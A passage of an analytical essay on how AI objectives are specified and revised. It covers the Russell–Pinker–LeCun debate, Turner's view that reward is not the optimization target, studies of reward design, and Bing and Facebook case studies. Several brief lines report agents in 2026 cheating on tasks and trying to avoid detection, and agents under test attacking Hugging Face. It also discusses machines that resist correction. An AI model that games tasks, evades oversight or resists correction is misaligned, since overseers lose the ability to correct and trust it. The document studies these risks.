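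Russell told the Future of Life Institute that a culture of safety consists of raising possible failures early. Before a reactor is built, nuclear engineers ask what would happen if the molten sodium in its pipes met the water on the turbine side. The comparison helps Hanson a little, since those engineers have a specific design to examine. In the same conversation, Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because we would probably get early warnings and could then restrict further development. So he, too, expects people to correct their course, but he doubts they will manage it if they refuse to discuss what could go wrong.

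Hanson also suggested that future AI might consist of many small services, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, none with a very broad scope of action. McCluskey raised the same alternative and expected developers to adopt it sooner than Russell's approach if it was a good route to human-level AI.

Dividing AI into narrow services would weaken the Midas argument at the step where the machine acts on a global scale. If a program that checks invoices has a bad objective, some invoices go unpaid until the accounts department replaces it. But limiting each service to one task does not limit how many people it reaches. Russell's usual example is the program that selects items for a social media feed, which does only that and does not represent its users as human beings, yet determines what billions of people read.

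### Pinker's "self-refuting" scenarios

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made a more sweeping objection before Russell's book appeared. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he discusses stories such as one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that is brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. Real AI, he writes, is "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety".

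Pinker's evidence comes from the history of accidents. Death rates at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, and he credits governments and engineers who learned from accident statistics. This is strong evidence that people revise technology and its rules after failures. But those lessons came from deaths and injuries, and societies could learn from them because each accident left nearly everyone else alive to change the rules. Pinker borrows the idea of corrective feedback from Wiener, but Wiener's 1960 essay was about machines that finish acting before the feedback arrives.

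Pinker's claim that a brilliant machine would understand what we meant is in tension with another point in his essay. He argues that an intelligent machine need not want power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." For the same reason, a machine could fully understand what people meant without trying to do it. When Pinker told Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast that a machine pursuing a single goal would be unintelligent by definition, Russell objected that he was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish". A machine that is intelligent in that sense would not be dangerous, but engineers still have to find out how to build one.

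Language models have since become much better at working out what people mean, so Pinker was right to expect crude misunderstandings to become rarer. But misunderstanding doesn't easily explain why an agent would cheat on a task and try to avoid detection, as Bengio reports of agents in 2026.

Pinker said in the podcast that even the stupid artefacts we live with serve more than one goal. His best example was the car. Designers don't build it only to get from A to B as fast as possible. They also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called the number of goals a red herring, because any consistent way of trading goals off against one another ranks possible futures, and that ranking is a single objective.

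Suppose a designer counts one decibel of noise as being as bad as two minutes of travel, and minimizes this score:

minutes + 2 × decibels

A 30-minute trip at 60 decibels scores 150, and a 35-minute trip at 55 decibels scores 145, so the designer accepts a slower, quieter car. The score now combines two goals but still gives no weight to exhaust fumes, so a designer who minimizes it will spend nothing on reducing them.

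Russell said the same would be true of an objective with a thousand terms, because there would probably be another million that nobody had thought of. People who list what humans care about never include the colour of the sky, but many of them would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He added that an optimizer tends to push whatever the objective omits to an extreme. If a program divides 100 acres between houses and offices and gets no credit for parks, it will leave no room for them, because every acre of park would lower its score.

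The catalytic converter fits both men's arguments. American manufacturers began fitting converters as standard in the mid-1970s because the law limited emissions. Designers did eventually add the missing goal, as Pinker would expect, but competent people had by then been building cars for most of a century without accounting for the harm to people who breathed the exhaust.

Pinker answered that the frightening stories still all involve one goal, and asked whether AI researchers really need a warning against building an all-powerful machine to maximize human happiness. The question is fair, because if the argument works for a thousand goals, Russell could have told a story with a thousand goals. Russell said he used the simple cases because people keep proposing simple solutions. Someone suggests an objective, someone else finds a way for it to go wrong, and both learn something about what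 they wanted. He invited Pinker to write out the correct objective in his next paper.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes Pinker's concession while explaining Russell's approach. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, he imagines a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. It carries on even when the park is on fire and the mother is screaming and barricading the door. Alexander remarks that nobody would ever design a babysitting robot this way. An engineer would presumably add a rule about fires, or a stop button. With only a rule about fires, though, the robot would still take the children to a flooded park. Russell wants a robot that treats the mother's screaming as evidence about what she wants, because she knows something on Saturday that the engineers did not know when they wrote the program.

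### How much testing can find

Pinker and Russell agreed that engineers should test AI before they give it control of anything. They disagreed about how much confidence this would justify. Russell's example was Intel's Pentium chip of the 1990s, which the company tested with billions of calculations without finding a fault in its circuits. (He said that the fault was in multiplication, but it was in division.)

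Random testing can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one calculation in ten billion, a billion random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding it. A chip is also an easy case, because everyone agrees on the right answer. Russell pointed out that to test a powerful AI in the same way, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and all the ways the machine might use it.

Russell left out how the Pentium fault was corrected, though. A mathematician found it after the chip had gone on sale, and Intel offered customers a replacement. Testing had missed the fault, but the correction worked because someone could check the chip's answers, most users came to little harm in the meantime, and a chip cannot prevent its own replacement.

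Russell's preferred alternative to testing is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input. He said it would have caught the Pentium fault. But verification only checks a design against its specification, so it cannot find anything that people forgot to specify. An engineer could prove that the navigation program always chooses the fastest route, and the program would still send the traffic past the school.

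Pinker's last argument was that the difficulties Russell raises for engineers apply to the machine too. If the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a system might do, it is also too complicated for the system to foresee everything people might do, so the all-conquering machine of the stories will never exist. This is a good reply to stories in which every step of the machine's plan works. It is less reassuring about ordinary harm, which requires no foresight, since the program that runs a social media feed can make people's lives worse without predicting them.

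### The reward and the learned goal

Alex Turner, who had criticized both sides of the Facebook thread, reviewed the book in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019). He praised Russell for teaching readers how almost any fixed objective can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, but he doubted Russell's remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, but it also has a reason to learn what people want by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer to them. For example, once every driver has told the navigation program about tolls, it has no further reason to defer to drivers about them.

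Shah thought that this mattered only if the machine had reached the wrong conclusion, because a machine that knew what people wanted would know that they do not want to die. McCluskey gives an example of a wrong conclusion, in which a naive machine predicts that King Midas will be happiest if everything he touches turns to gold. If that prediction becomes its objective, the machine will stop checking what the king wants and will resist learning that he regrets the change, so people would need to correct it.

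By 2022 Turner had a more basic objection, which also applied to his own review. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* he argued that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as a goal that the trained system will pursue.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows what he means. In one of the simplest methods, a neural network in situation *s* gives each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *s*). After the system has acted and received a reward *R*, training changes the network's parameters θ by

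Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and α is the learning rate, which sets the usual size of a step. With α at 0.01, a reward of 2 gives a step of 0.02 times that factor, and a reward of 0 gives no step. The reward therefore affects only how strongly training reinforces what the system has just done, which is why Turner compares it to a learning rate that varies from one piece of experience to the next. The formula does not put a description of the reward into the network.

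Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch coffee in a building where the coffee machine is always behind a blue door. The robot might learn to head for coffee or to head for blue doors. Both behaviours earn the same reward on every run, so the engineers cannot tell from the scores which one it learned. If the company then moves the coffee machine behind a red door, a robot that learned to head for blue doors will keep going to the blue one, even though the reward was correct throughout training.

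Researchers call the problem of getting a system to learn the intended goal from its training "inner alignment". Shah observed in 2019 that it arises only for systems that learn, and he suspected it would not arise for the kind of AI Russell expected. Russell thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed, and he told Pinker that he just smiled when people said they would surpass human intelligence by scaling up deep learning. But Shah could imagine powerful systems coming from learning alone. Developers made the agents of 2026 largely by training, so Turner's distinction matters more now than it seemed to when the book came out. Russell had made much the same point about trained systems, though, and Turner credits him in the review with explaining that nobody could say coherently what the "purpose" of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was.

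Turner's objection removes the first premise of the Midas argument for systems of this kind, because a trained machine does not necessarily choose the actions that best achieve the objective people gave it. If a coffee robot never tried disabling anyone during training, training never reinforced that behaviour, and the robot may never show it. A badly chosen reward could therefore lead to nothing worse than odd habits.

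But the objection raises another problem for engineers who rely on revision. After they correct the reward by adding a missing term, they still have to find out whether retraining has corrected the robot, including in situations that never came up in training. In proposing to add terms after a machine misbehaves, LeCun assumes that it will learn what each new term was for. On Turner's account, a machine could learn something different even if its reward were specified perfectly.

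So the Midas argument still holds in another form, with less certainty and a second source of error. The bad outcome follows mathematically from Russell's assumptions, but without them someone has to examine trained systems to see what they do.

### Resetting in the laboratory and in the world

Russell acknowledges that developers revise objectives. In the section on "beneficial machines" in the fourth edition of their textbook, he and Norvig write that a wrong objective is easy to fix in a laboratory or a simulator, where developers can reset the system, correct the objective and try again. AI researchers worked under these conditions for most of the field's history. Russell and Norvig argue that this approach is no longer viable as developers deploy increasingly capable systems in the real world, because a system with the wrong objective will do harm, and the more intelligent the system,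 the greater the harm.

Russell describes engineers' method and denies that it will carry over to deployment, so the critics cannot accuse him of not knowing how they work. This position is stronger than the one he sometimes takes in debate, where he points to the algorithm's fixed objective as if that settled the matter.

The textbook's conclusion is too sweeping, because only one part of the easy fix, the reset, is certain to fail outside the laboratory. The navigation company could correct its formula on Monday and try again, but it could not undo the week in which the cars drove past the school. Facebook also changed its objective after deployment, so the story Russell retold to Pinker is itself evidence that deployed systems can be revised. In his retelling, LeCun admits that clickthroughs were "the incorrect objective", but Russell wrote that line himself in the original thread.

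There is also no sharp boundary between the laboratory and the world. Trial releases and a restorable old version limit the harm, but restoring the software does not reverse its effects on users. A company with two billion users that tries something on 1% of them is experimenting on 20 million people. A test environment works as a laboratory only if the system cannot act outside it. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Their developers could change the objective and run the test again, but they could not undo the attack.

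## How practitioners choose and revise objectives: surveys, interviews and manuals

Russell's evidence for the standard model came mostly from textbooks and algorithms. Other researchers have asked engineers how they set objectives, watched them work and checked their published objectives.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that writers on reinforcement learning often treat the reward function as given and fixed, although in practice the right one is rarely clear. The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has four paragraphs on how to design a reward when there is no existing measure of success.

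### How common revision is

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% of them said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. That means they adjusted the reward after each round of training until the results satisfied them. Knox and colleagues had already found the same habit among researchers who train simulated cars. They wrote to the teams behind ten papers to ask how they had designed their rewards. Eight teams explained, and all eight had used trial and error.

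The samples are small, and Knox worked on both studies. But if the 24 experts were close to a random sample, the true share is very probably above 70%.

Engineers who maintain commercial systems also work in a loop. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 18 engineers working on applications including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. It describes their job as a continual cycle of four tasks: collecting and labelling data, experimenting to improve the model, evaluating it in stages as it is released, and monitoring it for drops in performance. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), which also draws on interviews with 18 engineers, reports that the main themes had emerged by the 16th interview and that the last few confirmed them. Eighteen interviews can show that some engineers work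 this way, but not what share of them do.

This is close to LeCun's picture of engineering, except that none of the four tasks is choosing what to optimize. Labelling comes closest, because labels contain part of the specification. Anyone who monitors a system for drops in performance has already decided how to measure performance. If the navigation company measured only minutes, its engineers would have seen no drop when traffic began to pass the school. The interviewers wanted to develop better tools for monitoring and debugging, so they may have heard less about how teams choose their objectives.

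### Tuning a reward until the system learns

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They recruited 30 participants at four American research universities, most of them graduate students. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The researchers scored the agent by how many of its 200 steps it spent not hungry.

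Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They received $40, and the ten with the best agents could earn another $10.

Participants knew exactly what the researchers wanted, and every algorithm on offer could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Yet 97% of participants added rewards for other things, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Most of these failures depended on the layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions were valid, compared with 47% when food and water were as far apart as possible.

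One participant gave the best condition, being neither hungry nor thirsty, a reward of 1 and the worst, being both, −1. The participant considered thirst worse than hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. These are sensible grades for the four conditions, but reinforcement learning adds rewards up over time. The best plan under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step while staying hungry. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39), and if it gets thirsty on the way, it loses 1 for every step back to the water. Most participants (83%) graded the conditions this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

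The participants would presumably have caught more of these errors if they had had more than an hour. The task was also hard enough that the researchers shrank the grid after the first 12 sessions. But the software picked a new layout at random each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who got easy layouts could finish with an agent that behaved well despite a bad reward function.

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works with only one learning algorithm. The training formula given earlier multiplies the reward by the learning rate, so a reward of 100 with a learning rate of 0.001 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. A designer who increases the rewards until training speeds up is therefore partly choosing a learning rate, and an algorithm with a higher learning rate may overshoot when trained on the same rewards. Booth and colleagues speculate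 that something like this happens.

To see how much settings matter, they trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions. One of these gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on this one with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry for an average of roughly 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes later rewards count for more, the average was about 13,000.

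The full set of reward functions ranked in almost unrelated orders at the two settings. The rank correlation was 0.07, which means that in a random pair of reward functions, the one that does better at one setting also does better at the other only about 54% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the researchers trained only ten agents per reward function at each setting, and the order of reward functions that are about equally good is largely luck. The example above is more reliable because they repeated it 1,000 times.

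They also concluded that 15 of 22 participants in the user study had overfitted their rewards, tuning them too closely to one algorithm or its settings. This figure is less convincing because a participant counted as overfitting if any reward function they had tried and dropped beat their final one by 20,000 steps out of a million under any of three standard algorithms, even one they had never used.

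Overfitting a reward to an algorithm and its settings does no harm if the team never changes them. But if the team changes its algorithm after months of adjusting the reward, it has to test the reward again, because the earlier tests showed only that the reward worked with the old algorithm.

### A reward that favours a crash

Knox and colleagues found faults in published reward functions without training anything. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They then compared the scores these papers' reward functions would give to a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crash the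 higher one.

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The reward is the sum of these terms:

- 1 for each metre of progress towards the destination
- 0.05 for each km/h of added speed
- −0.00002 for collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1
- −2 for being entirely on the pavement
- −2 for being entirely in the opposite lane

For a trip of 1 km at 60 km/h, Knox and colleagues calculate these totals:

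| Trip | Progress | Speed | Damage | Wrong lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

Wrecking the car costs as much as the car earns by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre.

A researcher who watched this car during training might see nothing wrong, because arriving safely scores twice as much as crashing and so the car still has a reason to avoid collisions. The fault matters when the car could refuse to drive, for example in thick fog, because this reward makes setting off better than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers, and they suggest that trial and error had removed any. This supports the engineers' method, but trial and error removes only the faults that show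 up in the trips people test.

A bigger crash penalty is hard to introduce. For staying parked to score higher than driving when a crash is guaranteed, the penalty would have to be more than 501. To make driving worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once in 100,000 successful trips, it would have to be about 100 million. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car's driving improves.

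Under all nine reward functions, including the two that passed the first test, a car could crash more often than a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old and still score higher than if it had stayed parked. Even under the strictest, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. These are rough estimates that depend on assumptions about speeds and routes. One of the seven reward functions that scored the crash higher was for a racing video game. All nine came from research papers, so they don't show that any company used such a reward in a car on the road.

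At least 13 of the 19 papers also went against the advice in Russell and Norvig's textbook to reward the results you want rather than the behaviour you think will produce them. They rewarded behaviour such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. LeCun, who had blamed bad objectives on incompetence, co-wrote one of the 13 papers, which penalises the car for getting close to other vehicles. Knox and colleagues call the work they reviewed excellent in many regards.

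### Letting the available data decide

In business, a team may revise its objective several times before it has a working system. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at an American company they call DataVector, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and carried out more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

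The business analysts first decided that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads. Market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get financing, so the task became predicting who scored above 500.

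Many of the scores came only as a range from 476 to 525. For people in that range, the best model did little better than chance. The data scientists added free tax data, which did not help, and decided against paying for better data. The company then halted the project.

The team revised its objective repeatedly, but not because anyone had seen it cause harm. It moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores because it had more data on the scores, and this took the objective further from what the managers had asked for. A person with a score of 490 whom a particular dealer would gladly finance was a good lead under the earlier definition and a bad one under the last. None of the definitions accounted for whether the borrower would be better off with the loan. Passi and Barocas conclude that people rarely make these choices with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

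The researchers chose this project because the redefinitions were especially easy to see, though they noticed similar dynamics in other projects at the company. Since CarCorp never released the model, we can't tell from this case how the company would have responded to complaints.

Passi and Barocas also explain how a test can repeat the error in an objective. Suppose a police force uses arrests as a proxy for crime, and its officers arrest people from one group more readily than people from other groups who do the same things. A model trained on the arrests will learn this bias. If the engineers also test the model against arrests, it will score well for reproducing the bias, and they will see no reason to revise anything.

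### Google's rules for revising an objective

In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a manual of 43 rules based on Google's experience, Martin Zinkevich treats the first objective as a draft. He advises teams to track many metrics, meaning any numbers they care about, but to begin by optimizing a simple one, such as whether a user clicked on a link. He advises against having the algorithm infer whether users are happy, because that is too hard to measure. He adds that there is often no "true" objective, and that colleagues often cannot agree on one. Russell's premise that people cannot state their objectives completely is thus part of ordinary advice to engineers.

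Zinkevich gives three signs that a team should look at its objective again:

- New models score higher on the objective, but the team keeps deciding not to launch them.
- Changes that make the model's predictions more accurate increasingly make the product worse.
- Members of the team dislike something about the product that the objective does not measure. They should turn the complaint into a number, for instance by paying people to rate results, and then decide whether to add it to the objective.

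He gives an example from Google's app store, where a search for "free games" returns a joke app near the top. An engineer could tell the model which apps are jokes, but if the objective is to maximize installs, and people install the joke app, this information will not make the model rank it lower. The team has to measure the problem and change the objective.

When teams decide whether to launch a new model, Zinkevich recommends looking at less direct measures, such as whether users come back the next day, which they can compare in A/B tests. These measures are also proxies. He suggests that happy users will stay on a site longer, while LeCun told Russell that Facebook had stopped using time spent as a criterion. If users stay longer because they cannot find what they want, a team that checks clicks against time spent may approve a bad change because both measures improve. Zinkevich accepts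 that only human judgement can connect an objective to users' well-being.

Teams can be slow to notice problems even when they are measuring the right thing. Zinkevich reports that one data table in the app store went six months without an update, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. He warns that such failures are easy to miss because a learning system adjusts to stale data and gets worse only gradually.

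The manual is advice, so it doesn't show how many teams follow it. But Zinkevich says many teams have launched a new model at least once a quarter for years, and he lists adjusting the objective as one of the three basic reasons for doing so.

### Which senses of "fixed" fit

If "fixed" means never revised, the standard model misdescribes nearly everyone in these studies. In Booth's study, 28 of the 30 participants changed their first reward function, even though they had only an hour.

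"Constant during one training run" describes practice much better. In the trial and error that Booth and Knox describe, practitioners change the reward between runs. A collision penalty that rises during training would be an exception, but Knox and colleagues proposed it as an improvement on what they had found.

There is less evidence about whether objectives stay constant in deployment, because the experiments on rewards ended in the laboratory and CarCorp never released its model. Zinkevich's account suggests that objectives usually stay the same from one launch to the next, even when a model, such as a spam filter, needs new data every day. But he also recommends adding a "policy layer", a few simple rules that adjust the model's results before users see them. A team could change those rules without changing the model's objective.

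Practitioners vary a good deal in how methodically they revise objectives. Zinkevich's rules amount to a method that specifies what to measure and what signs to look for. People who design rewards for reinforcement learning mostly improvise. Booth's participants relied on folklore, intuition and guesswork as well as reasoning, though half identified a specific error at least once before changing a reward.

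Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers learn something about what they want by watching a system, and change the reward only to match. They object to redefining the task to make it easier to learn. Like Booth and colleagues, they recommend keeping two reward functions, one that states the task and is used to judge results, and another that engineers can adjust to help the system learn. A team could then change its training without losing track of its purpose, but the first reward function could still be wrong.

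Researchers have made some progress on checking for that. In 2021 Knox and colleagues could find no research on how to measure whether a reward matches the interests of the people it affects. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that researchers on autonomous driving still pay too little attention to designing rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's ranking. The paper warns that the result may mislead designers if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. The measure also depends on which behaviours the person ranks. Someone who compared only trips in clear weather could approve the CARLA reward without discovering that it would send the car out in fog.

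## Search engines and social media feeds whose objectives were changed

Deployed systems are a better test of the revision loop than reward functions used only in laboratories. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Facebook's News Feed are unusually well documented because Microsoft's engineers published an account of their own mistake and journalists obtained Facebook's internal memos.

### The fault that made Bing more money

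Microsoft tries out changes to Bing in A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. In one test, a bug gave one group very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a bigger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug counted as a large improvement by their usual measures.

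People who don't find what they want search again, and they click on more ads because the ads look more relevant beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. They write that if the measures had been sound, Microsoft should have made its search results worse on purpose.

They worked out what was wrong by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

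queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries depends on the number of users, sessions per user and queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users is useless as a measure in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since people may search more because they are struggling or less because they have given up. Sessions per user should rise if satisfied people come back more often, so Bing made it a key part of the criterion for judging experiments.

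Suppose Bing users average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in all. When the results get worse, they make 2.25 queries per session but come back only 9.8 times. That is about 22 queries a month, 10% more than before, although sessions have fallen by 2%. A team that looked only at queries would launch the worse version. The gain would disappear once a tenth of the users had abandoned Bing, but the team could not have foreseen that from the test.

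Kohavi and colleagues do not report whether sessions per user fell during the faulty test. The case therefore shows that the old measure was wrong, but not that the new one would have caught the fault. They acknowledge that the new measure also depends on the assumption that a better experience will eventually bring in more users.

### Guardrails in use

Kohavi and colleagues recommend looking for revenue increases that do not reduce sessions per user. This makes sessions per user a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse when a team tries to improve another.

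Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, gives an example of a good change that passed its guardrails. A few hours after Bing began testing a new title layout, the team got an alert that revenue was too high. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, like a page that shows only ads, but this time the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The team repeated the experiment several times to make sure.

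The replacement seems to have lasted. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes Bing's criterion as weighing revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. This account comes from Bing's own experimenters, though, and outsiders have not checked whether Bing's users are better off.

Bing's engineers had an advantage in this case because the fault was a bug, and anyone who looked at the results could see that they were bad. If an engineer had proposed a new ranking method that made the results only slightly worse, the same measures would have counted in its favour, and nobody would have had a reason to be suspicious. Engineers could not have relied on their instincts either, since only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved what they were meant to improve. Even with an obvious bug, the analysis was slow, and each of the five puzzles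 in the paper took weeks or months of work.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Sessions per user is a suitable measure for a search engine because people visit it to get something done. Frequent visits to a social media feed could mean that people enjoy it or that they find it hard to stop using it.

LeCun told Russell in 2019 that Facebook had dropped clickthroughs, and later time spent, as objectives. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal for the feed's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that found passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

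He had another reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. People had also been posting less of their own material for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Facebook called the new objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points:

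- 1 for a like
- 5 for a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation
- 30 for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The first version took just over a month to build, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In an internal note, staff asked how they could use rigorous research to weigh a like against a comment in so little time. Facebook told CNN that it had done significant research and tested various versions. It also said the update was not a "sea change" because it already took likes, comments and shares into account.

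The points did not depend on what people were saying. In 2018 the publisher BuzzFeed posted an article called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments. If all of them counted as significant, they were worth 480,000 points, the same as 480,000 likes. In many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed for writing the article or argued with each other about race.

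The change worked by Facebook's measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and pressured his staff to make bad content. He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, but Facebook's researchers were hearing similar complaints from political parties. In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones, citing the new ranking. Spanish parties told them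 that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

### How long the corrections took

Facebook changed the points in its feed formula, but slowly. One problem was "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it spread from user to user. Staff found that reducing the weight of this part for posts about civic affairs and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

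Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

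Facebook also changed the weight it gave reaction emojis. In 2017 it began counting each one as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Staff proposed cutting that weight in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 Facebook reduced the weight to one and a half likes. By that September, different reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

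| What went wrong | In use from | Early internal sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and reshares counted too heavily | January 2018 | User surveys, summer 2018 | Spring 2020 for civic and health posts; wider tests on political posts from August 2021 |
| A reaction emoji counted as five likes | 2017 | Proposal to cut it, 2019 | Reduced in 2020 |

LeCun was right that Facebook could change an objective quickly, since it built this one in little more than a month. The evidence supports his claim that people correct bad effects when they emerge much less well. Facebook took nearly two years from the first surveys to make a partial correction, and three to get to the wider tests on political posts. In September 2019, LeCun cited the preference for friends' posts as a correction, almost certainly referring to the 2018 change. By then Facebook staff had been reporting that change's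 side effects for about a year, though LeCun may not have known.

### Failing to notice and declining to act

Some of the delay was technical. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. The surveys showed that users were unhappy, but staff still had to find out which part of the formula was responsible and find an alternative objective. The old objective was not an obvious choice, because Facebook had abandoned it for good reasons.

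By April 2020 these excuses no longer applied to downstream MSI. Staff had identified the cause and tested a remedy, and the recorded reason for not extending the remedy was that it might reduce interactions. Facebook was using MSI as a guardrail metric, as Bing had used one to avoid making money at the expense of users, but in this case the guardrail kept staff from correcting the faulty objective.

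Facebook had non-commercial reasons for some refusals. A staff member said the company made its 2019 decision on emojis out of caution, because it did not want to distinguish one emotion from another. Changing the feed also hurt people who depended on it. The local news site Topix lost 53% of its traffic after the 2018 change, and Republican officials complained that Facebook was suppressing conservative posts.

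Microsoft had less reason than Facebook to resist correcting the fault, because Bing's users could have gone to another search engine if its results had stayed bad. Facebook's users said their feeds were worse, yet more of them came back each day. Some of the harm, such as nastier politics in Poland, also affected people who may never have used Facebook. A company that responds mainly to losing users will correct the errors that drive them away and may leave the others for years.

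### What stayed fixed

Russell assumed that Facebook was still optimizing a fixed objective after it gave up clickthroughs. That is roughly true of the feed between revisions, when a fixed set of points determined which posts did well, though the points were not the same for everyone. By April 2020 Facebook was treating some subjects differently, and it was making similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

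The feed also received information from its users at run-time, as Russell wants machines to do, but its formula counted some of their complaints as approval. The Hill reports that Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry emoji on posts they did not like. The formula counted each angry emoji as five likes, and users did not know that using it would bring them more of the same.

Facebook kept engagement as a company goal through every revision and gave it a great deal of weight. But its managers traded it off against other goals, whereas Russell's coffee robot would have pursued its objective whatever the consequences. In 2018, Zuckerberg accepted a fall in the time people spent on Facebook. When Facebook put less weight on comments and shares of political posts in 2021, its vice president Lars Backstrom said that the disadvantages of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects had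 come to outweigh the benefits.

### What the courts found in 2026

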